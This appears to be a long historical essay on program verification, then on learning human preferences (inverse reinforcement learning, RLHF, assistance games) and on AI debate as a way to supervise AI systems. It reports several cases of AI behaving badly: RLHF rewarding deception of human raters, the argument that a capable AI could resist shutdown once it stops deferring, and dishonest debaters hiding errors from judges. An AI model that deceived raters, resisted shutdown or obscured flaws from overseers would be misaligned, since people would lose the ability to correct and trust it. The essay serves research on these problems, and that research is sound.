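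On the length of proofs, Maurer compared verifiers with compilers, which translate code written by people into machine instructions. Nobody reads a compiler's output either, but people learn to trust the compiler, and Maurer hoped they would learn to trust verifiers in the same way. Maurer thought the argument about statements with impossibly long proofs resembled an old mistake about halting. No method can decide for every program whether it will stop, but people can still prove that a particular program stops, as the sorting example shows.

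A colleague of Maurer's had been unable to explain why the sorting program stopped. Maurer was about a mile down the motorway from the colleague's office when he thought of counting all the out-of-order pairs, and he rushed back to explain. De Millo and colleagues, by contrast, had claimed that anyone who ran into the hall with news of a verification would become a pariah.

They replied that the story supported their side. Maurer could enjoy thinking about the program because it was short and elegant, they argued, but he would hardly feel the same about a report-generating program in a company's accounting software. They added that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. That was a fair challenge in 1979. Maurer had offered to verify a two-page cheque-printing program for about $10,000, and admitted that the price made no commercial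 sense.

### Fetzer's objection about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a separate objection in *Program verification* (1988). Logic can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure, but running a program is a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee how a physical process will turn out. The proof about the sorting program, for instance, assumes that the machine compares and stores numbers correctly. If a memory chip fails, the list may come out in the wrong order even though every step of the proof is valid.

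Ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to Communications of the ACM, which had published it (*Editorial Process Verification*, 1989). They said that Fetzer had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee, and that researchers were already applying formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had made such claims in substance, and that a computer with a verified design is still a physical object.

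Fetzer also denied having called verification useless. He said people should not pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. This objection is correct, but it gives researchers little reason to abandon verification. Engineers still do calculations for bridges, even though those calculations don't cover a corroded bolt. Researchers can reduce what they take on trust by extending a proof from the source code down to the machine instructions and the chip design, though some assumption about the physical world always remains.

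### Effects on funding and careers

Evidence that the 1979 article damaged the field is thin. Gasarch (2021), in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, reported that it reduced funding and discouraged students, but gave no figures. His source was an online discussion with De Millo and Lipton, who had some reason to remember their article as influential. A reader who had written a 120-page survey of the field replied angrily that the article had cost many people their jobs, also without giving figures. Gasarch answered that the article might have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people stopped working on a problem because they had heard it was hopeless. Another reader compared the article's effect to that of *Perceptrons* and was still waiting for verification to recover as neural networks had.

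In *Too Much Debate?*, a 2010 exchange in Communications of the ACM, De Millo and Lipton said that the verification literature of 1979 to 1990 contained almost no citations of their article. They named Donald MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) as the definitive history of the affair. Moshe Vardi, the journal's editor in 2010, thought the article "rather misguided" in hindsight but recalled that it had deeply affected him as a graduate student.

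Money and students were available in Britain. In *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson (2025) recalls applying for a grant in 1985 to build a new proof assistant, Isabelle, before any working system existed. He received the grant, and development began in earnest in 1986. Meanwhile, a Cambridge colleague attracted energetic doctoral students to HOL, another proof assistant, which institutes around the world used.

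Verification also had a poor practical record. Projects of the late 1960s set out to prove by computer that programs met their specifications, but more than twenty years later van Emden wrote in an editorial that they had not affected how anyone built software. Even Hoare, who had published rules for program proofs in 1969, came to agree. In a passage that Gasarch quotes, Hoare admitted to having been the "most mistaken" of the researchers who expected programmers to embrace formal methods, since most failures had turned out to come from badly analysed requirements or bad management. Funders could have lost interest because of this record alone, without reading De Millo and colleagues.

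### CompCert, seL4 and HACMS

Proof assistants revived program verification. Because the software checks every step, users don't have to read the proof, though they still have to trust the checker and understand the theorem. The first such system, Automath, dates from 1967, before the critique, but using proof assistants on realistic software took several more decades of work on the tools.

Two projects revived program verification, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports the effort each took. CompCert, which the paper dates to 2005, is a compiler for the programming language C. Its proof establishes that the instructions it produces behave as the original program prescribes, even after the compiler rearranges the code to make it faster. The proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. seL4, which followed in 2009, is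 a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Its verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, ten times as many lines as the printout that De Millo and colleagues had presented as absurd.

A testing project then supplied the objective evidence they had asked for. Csmith is a tool that writes random but valid C programs, runs them through several compilers and looks for disagreements. A comment below Lipton (2019), *A Polemical Overreach?*, quotes its developers' findings. Csmith found bugs in every compiler they tested. In every compiler except CompCert, some of these bugs were in the middle stages, which rearrange and optimise the code. CompCert's proof covered those stages, and Csmith found none there. By early 2011, the version of CompCert then under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith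 could not find a case of wrong output, although the developers had used about six years of processor time looking. Random testing can't show that no bug exists, and the proof did not cover the stage that reads the source text or the final translation into machine code.

The American defence research agency DARPA applied the approach to vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Its teams put seL4 and other verified components on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The organisers gave professional attackers control of a non-critical part of the helicopter's computer, and the attackers could not get from there to the flight controls. Much of the software on board was unverified, but the verified components isolated it from the critical parts, so the teams could protect a large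 system by verifying only a few components.

### How the premises held up

Machine checking answered the objection about length. Maurer's comparison with compilers was a good forecast, since people now rely on proofs that nobody has read from beginning to end. The theorems about impossibly long proofs concerned the worst case, which did not arise for the statements needed for CompCert and seL4. Long proofs still took a great deal of work, with twenty person-years spent on seL4, the core of one operating system, although language models have since begun to write long proofs in days.

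In 2010 De Millo and Lipton stood by their prediction that "human-written proofs of real systems" would fail, and said that none yet existed. That prediction is narrower than their original claim. In 1979 they had also rejected automatic verifiers and called verifications worthless unless people could read and refine them. The seL4 proof is a long formal text that people wrote and a machine checked, and it is useful even without people reading and refining it.

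De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that mathematicians want a proof to do more than establish that a theorem is true. Lipton's 2019 reassessment, which admits to "mixed feelings" about their article, contrasts two proofs about packing spheres. Thomas Hales's proof in three dimensions was so hard to check that he turned to formal methods. Maryna Viazovska's proof in eight dimensions was so clear that within a week it led to a proof in twenty-four. For Lipton, a great proof helps people prove something new, but a helicopter passenger doesn't need the proof about its software to do that. A traditional proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) resolves the disagreement by separating these jobs, so that a computer can take over the certifying while people do the explaining.

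The premise about changing software was partly right. A changed program does need a new proof, but much of the old one usually remains valid. Maurer had pointed out that an unaltered subroutine still meets its specification. A proof assistant can recheck the rest of the proof and identify the steps that fail. Repairing those steps takes skilled labour, so verification suits stable components better than software whose requirements change every week.

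The objection about specifications has held up best. Gasarch describes a talk in which Hoare proved a sorting program correct, then pointed out that a program printing only zeros would have met the same incomplete specification. Lipton told a similar story about someone who verified a program against a specification so empty that every program satisfied it. A proof assistant would accept both proofs, because both are valid.

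Lipton asks in his post, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" People have to check a specification by reading it, trying it on examples and comparing it with what they want, which is the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues said proofs depend on. This is manageable for a compiler, whose job takes one sentence to describe, although the formal version also needs exact definitions of C and of the machine's instructions. It is much harder for most other software. In 2010 De Millo and Lipton wrote that no formal specifications existed for Windows 7 or for the thousands of iPhone apps people downloaded every day.

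## Learning what people want from their behaviour, 2000 to 2026

Nobody can write a complete specification of what people want from a general-purpose AI assistant. Since about 2000, researchers have tried instead to have machines infer people's goals from their behaviour. Critics responded with a theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal goals, and many researchers thought the most ambitious version of the idea needed far too much computation. A less ambitious version has since become the standard way to train AI assistants.

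### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and receives a number, the reward, for each one. By trial and error it develops a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, that earns as much total reward as possible. A programmer usually picks the reward, and a small mistake can have absurd results. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up.

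*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for a reward that would make it so, but found that many rewards do. If every action earns zero, all policies earn the same total, so any behaviour is optimal. Doubling every reward also doesn't change which policy is best.

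Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates. They preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. They also added a penalty favouring rewards that are zero in all but a few situations, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These rules select a definite reward, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the right one.

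*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, later resolved the ambiguity for agents that earn a bonus for varying their choices. Such an agent sometimes takes its second-best or third-best action, and how often it takes each action is evidence of how much it values that action.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng chose the easier aim of performing about as well as an expert without necessarily finding the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might be speed, distance from other cars and time spent in the right lane. If the machine's driving has the same average amount of each feature as the expert's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are, so the machine doesn't have to learn them.

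### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

People forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so a machine that watches them has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine can't do this from behaviour alone.

They model a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Suppose someone can have tea or coffee every morning and always picks tea. At least three pairs of reward and planner explain this.

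| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What an assistant should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Tea |
| Perfectly mistaken tea-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Coffee |
| Person with no preference | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards | Either |

Watching the person for another thousand mornings would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict that the person will have tea every time. Asking them would not help either, because their answer is one more piece of behaviour, and someone who is perfectly mistaken about tea would also say that they love it.

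In general, for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data on behaviour can't identify the person's reward. If the machine assumes nothing about the person's rationality, then whatever policy it follows, some reward remains possible under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

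Most people would object that the tea-hater is a silly explanation and that a sensible machine would prefer a simpler one. This is Occam's razor, and it rescues many other kinds of learning from similar theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it fails here. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argued as follows:

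1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the three explanations in the table with a few more lines of code. For the tea-lover, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward.
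3. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, and the true one can't beat them by more than a few lines.

The true explanation can be changed in a similar way, however complicated it is. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and hardly lengthens the program, so simplicity can't be used to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

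These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the true explanation is much more complex than the three simple ones. A true account would have to state the strength of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against Occam's razor doesn't need it, because the machine would be unable to choose even if the true explanation were only as complex as the others.

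Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that existing methods were "fundamentally and philosophically incapable" of finding a reasonable reward, but wrote that this was no reason for despair. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann called these *normative assumptions* and suggested building a minimal set of them into machines. The theorem rules out learning goals from behaviour without any such assumptions, but doesn't settle how well a machine could do with a few.

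### Learning a backflip from comparisons

A method with a normative assumption had appeared six months earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described training agents on people's judgements instead of their actions, an approach that became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human one.

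Three processes run at the same time. The agent practises, trying to maximise a predicted reward. A person watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network, the *reward model*, adjusts its predictions to fit these choices. If r(A) is the predicted reward added up over clip A, the model's probability that the person prefers A to B is

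P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with a difference in points giving the chance that one player beats another. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the loss

−Σ [μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. The value of μ is 1 for the clip the person chose and 0 for the other, or ½ for each if the person called it a tie. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to 84% and means that no difference in reward, however large, gives more than 95%.

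In tests where the researchers hid the true reward from the agent, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but on the driving game Enduro it did better than one trained in the same way on the game's real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

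The best-known result was a backflip by a simulated robot called Hopper. It isn't clear how to write a reward for a backflip, but the researchers could easily tell which of two clips looked more like one. After they made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

In another experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent then found behaviour that the early clips had not covered. Collecting new comparisons during training helped because people could then judge the agent's new behaviour.

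### InstructGPT

Five years later, OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions. GPT-3, its largest model at the time, had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and trained new versions of GPT-3 in three steps. The model first imitated answers the contractors had written. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model learned through reinforcement learning to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

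The contractors preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks where an answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no better on tests of social bias.

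The people who compared the small and large models had also supplied the preferences that shaped the training, which makes the result less surprising than it sounds. But a separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, favoured InstructGPT about as strongly. A modest amount of human judgement had made the smaller model much better at what users wanted done, though not more capable in general.

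### Treating human error as random

RLHF avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming that people are *noisily rational*. In the comparison formula, a higher reward always makes a person more likely to choose a clip, and any mistakes are random. This excludes the person who hates tea but always chooses it by mistake, because anyone who usually chooses tea must value it more than the alternative. The assumption is normative, and no number of comparisons could confirm it.

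The drawback is that the reward model treats every consistent mistake as a preference. Suppose a language model gives two kinds of answer, one correct and plain, the other wrong but confident, and 70% of people choose the confident one. Under the basic formula, the loss is lowest when the wrong answer's reward is higher than the correct one's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Asking more people of the same kind only makes this estimate more precise. Armstrong and Mindermann had made the same criticism of noisy rationality, which they considered too strong an assumption because it leaves out bias. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the model of human behaviour each standard method can tolerate.

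Evidence of this drawback has accumulated as models have improved. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which people gave good ratings to unhelpful behaviour that had fooled them, so training rewarded deception and manipulation. The problem gets worse as tasks become harder for people to check, which is one reason for proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Laidlaw and colleagues also write that RLHF for language models usually rewards a single reply. Because a clarifying question tends to look less helpful than a confident guess, this training discourages a model from asking what the user meant.

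RLHF also doesn't recover the values of people in general. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Like Abbeel and Ng, they succeeded by aiming for good performance instead of a person's true reward. A chatbot that most users find helpful is valuable, but it doesn't show that a machine can discover what people want when their judgements are wrong.

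### Machines that are uncertain about the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed a more ambitious approach in 2016. They pointed out that a robot shouldn't simply copy a person's goals. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself. They also pointed out that people have reason to teach a robot that they know is learning from them, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for.

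Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a game for two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a range of possible values for θ and updates its beliefs by watching what the human does. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*.

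In one of their examples, a human makes two office supplies by hand, and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.04. A robot that takes this at face value infers a preference for paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. A method that assumes people always act as they would alone would misread the choice to make one of each.

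Uncertainty about the goal also gives a machine a reason to accept correction. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the proposal, gives the example of a robot that might book an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. The robot estimates that the booking's value to Alice is between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the robot lets Alice decide first, she will refuse whenever the value is negative, and the average rises to 18. A robot designed to satisfy Alice's preferences will therefore leave the decision to her, and the same reasoning applies when the decision is whether to switch the robot off.

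### Deference that runs out

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that this deference is temporary. In the hotel example, once the robot knows that the booking is worth 20 to Alice, it gains nothing by asking before it acts. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that a capable AI would anticipate this. It could avoid shutdown, learn all it can about people's goals and then act on what it has learned, which it would judge better than leaving the job to less capable humans.

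That would be harmless if the AI ended up with the right goal. But if its initial assumptions exclude the right goal, no amount of learning will lead to it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary AI that is certain people want paperclips but unsure of the colour. It has a reason to cooperate only until somebody tells it that their favourite colour is red.

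In a short exchange with Yudkowsky, also reported in the post, Russell argued that a method for learning values is real progress even if it doesn't contain the answer, just as an algorithm for finding square roots is progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that this doesn't help anyone switch off a machine that has learned the wrong ones. Russell maintained that the machine would still let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original work.

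Yudkowsky's point is a sound criticism of relying on uncertainty alone for safety. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes the problem more serious, because an assistance game also needs assumptions about how people's actions reflect their goals, and wrong assumptions can make a machine very confident in a wrong goal. But Arbital's argument is about systems intelligent enough to predict what they will later learn and to resist shutdown. It gives much less reason to avoid assistance games for systems that people can still easily stop.

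### From twenty goals to 10^400

An objection about computation held back practical work. To play an assistance game well, a machine has to plan while the human's goal stays hidden. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and in general such problems are intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game reduces to a POMDP, which makes it exponentially easier than cooperative games in which both players have private information, but they acknowledged that the reduced problem could still be very hard.

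Much of the difficulty was that the reduction requires a plan for what the human would do under every possible goal. With five actions and ten goals, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor, without losing the best solution, by using the fact that the human knows the goal. The method also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

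Others doubted that the game captured the hard part. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution might be for the user to send θ to the agent, which would then use ordinary reinforcement learning. Real users have no such number to send, and the game leaves out a central problem, which is finding good ways for them to communicate their intentions.

By 2025, most researchers had dismissed assistance games for complex settings because of "seemingly insurmountable challenges", according to Laidlaw and colleagues. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose group at Berkeley included Russell, built a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan.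 Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. They thought the problem was that PPO had to use a very noisy signal to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time.

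Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates these tasks. It extends AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by simulating possible moves before choosing one. AlphaZero is given the rules and the conditions for winning, but an assistant isn't given the goal or the human's next actions. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both, including the probability of each type of block at each location, and uses these predictions in its simulations.

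To train the assistant, the researchers also needed a simulated human. Programs that built houses as efficiently as possible were poor models of people, and programs that only imitated people made errors that accumulated. The best simulated human combined imitation with planning. The imitation data came from just 18 building sessions with five people.

With this simulated human, human actions per house fell from 245 to 179, and the assistant built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. In a study with real people, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and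 the person removed one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

The experiment refutes the view that assistance games work only in toy problems with a handful of goals. As with the travelling salesman problem, the hardness results for POMDPs remain true, but houses have enough structure for an approximate method to work. The experiment doesn't show that assistance games are better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, partly because people would struggle to say whether one step left was better than one step up. The imitation-trained assistant was also a weak baseline, since it learned from only about nine sessions of an expert helper.

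The experiment also did not test the deference argument. The assistant had no off switch to protect, and the researchers had defined the goals and the scoring precisely. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest simulating users who have hidden tasks and having another model judge whether the assistant completed them. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score unless it also fooled the judge.

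### Did language models refute the pessimists?

While assistance games were still confined to small problems, chatbots had improved enough that people began to dispute earlier predictions about alignment. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should now consider alignment easier than they once had. He distinguished the problem of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of making an AI care about that function. Barnett thought OpenAI's GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

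Barnett quoted MIRI's writing to show that its researchers had expected both problems to be hard. In an essay by Yudkowsky, a genie that must get someone's mother out of a burning building does so in a way the person never intended. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional portrayal of AI. Soares had also written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

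Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. Yudkowsky said he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. The hard part, in his view, was making the AI itself prefer those things, and the complexity of human values mattered because few possible sets of preferences would match them. Another commenter compared asking GPT-4 moral questions to phoning a stranger and asking what is good. The stranger might answer well, the commenter argued, but nobody thinks that this solves alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

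The historical record partly supports both sides. In a research agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form. MIRI proposed that machines learn these intentions from data instead, but warned that a system smart enough to work out the intended goal would still need to be built to pursue it. So Yudkowsky is right that the distinction between understanding a goal and caring about it was not a late excuse. But MIRI's researchers also presented specification as a serious difficulty, as Barnett says, and one of them conceded that they had not expected GPT-4-level language ability so early.

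A year later Barnett restated the claim more clearly, saying that language models usually do what their users mean, whereas the older thought experiments had imagined a machine that follows a flawed goal to its literal extreme. This describes the models' ordinary behaviour well, and the thought experiments had led people to expect otherwise. Armstrong and Mindermann's work suggests an explanation. Human writing is full of remarks about what people want and where they go wrong, and a model that learns to use those remarks as people do picks up many of the normative assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply.

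Answering ordinary questions sensibly is still an easier test than the one Barnett's first problem implies. MIRI's researchers wanted a function that a powerful system could maximise safely, and maximising a function exposes its gaps, as the endless rallies in Pong showed. GPT-4's answers to users' questions don't show whether its judgements would remain sensible if another system searched for outcomes that GPT-4 would rate highly.

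The second problem is harder to test because researchers disagree about what would count as caring. One commenter asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, accepted that current language models care about people's preferences in some sense, and said the question was whether more powerful ones would do so robustly. Kovarik would change position if, for example, users could not trick a language model into breaking its rules even when it had no extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

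## Debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them, 2018 to 2026

RLHF trains AI systems on human judgements, so it stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In 2018 three researchers at OpenAI proposed that a second AI system could help by pointing out flaws in the first one's answer. Others then found that a dishonest debater could make arguments whose errors nobody could locate, and that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions. Later experiments went better, though mostly on one kind of task.

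### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game for two AI systems. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. After training, a system can give its opening answer without a debate.

Suppose two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge follows only this line of objections and never sees every argument for each place. But if both sides always choose their strongest reply, the result of this line is evidence about the others. Similarly, an amateur who can't judge a professional's move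 in Go can still count the score at the end of the game.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show where this is true, but supported it with an analogy from complexity theory. In the analogy, a judge working alone can answer questions in P, and a judge checking one system's answer can handle those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved, in any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size.

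For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob makes her split the total between the two halves of the range, picks the half with the false count, and repeats the process on that half.

| Range | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

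Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge needs to check only that one number. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits. But at each split, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. The theorem ensures this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a program that recognises handwritten digits from only six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the program picked the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. Without that rule, the figure fell to 74.4%. The debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves, so the experiment provided little evidence about debates in ordinary language.

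### Errors that neither side can find

By 2020, Barnes and Christiano had tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions with surprising answers (*Debate update*). Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used words ambiguously, and new rules dealt with much of this. One rule let a debater question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the rest of the debate, which made it hard for the opponent to change their story halfway through. But the researchers found no solution to what they called *obfuscated arguments*.

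They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could use that ability to find the factors.

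A larger example shows why random checks don't help much. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. A sound argument of the same length would pass every check, so a judge who starts with even odds and finds 20 good steps should raise the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to 50.5%. For a 95% chance of catching the error, the judge would have to check 950 steps, and debate is meant to make such extensive checking unnecessary.

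Debaters can build such arguments without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano described a debater repeatedly choosing a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After ten independent sub-claims, a debater with a wrong answer has a 99.9% chance of having assumed at least one false one. As far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied, and they saw no easy way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

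Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could still trust an argument that was short enough to search or would survive a few mistakes, but they thought that many important decisions had no such argument behind them. The 2018 theorem was still correct, since debaters with unlimited computing power would find the false step, but it didn't apply to debaters that anyone could build.

### Short debates about science-fiction stories

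A group at New York University tested the simpler question of whether arguments for both sides help people at all. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers argued for right or wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words, supporting each argument with one to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and any help they received.

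Judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time on the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, which made up about half the total. Their accuracy was 73.3% when they also saw quotations, and 71.7% when they saw both quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues said this result was not strong evidence against debate, because the two writers had never answered each other.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each decision and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. These experiments are good evidence that a brief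 exchange adds little when judges can look up the answer themselves, but Irving and colleagues had designed debate for a different situation.

The two setbacks changed how researchers studied debate but did not cause a general retreat. Barnes and Christiano cut back most clearly, citing obfuscated arguments. They were considering other ways to trust what a model has learned, and thought theory or machine-learning experiments suited that work better than more human debates. Irving kept working on the theory of debate, later at Google DeepMind. The New York group began piloting a new design in autumn 2022, just as its second negative result appeared. Unlike the perceptron, debate was therefore never abandoned for long.

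### Judges who cannot read the story

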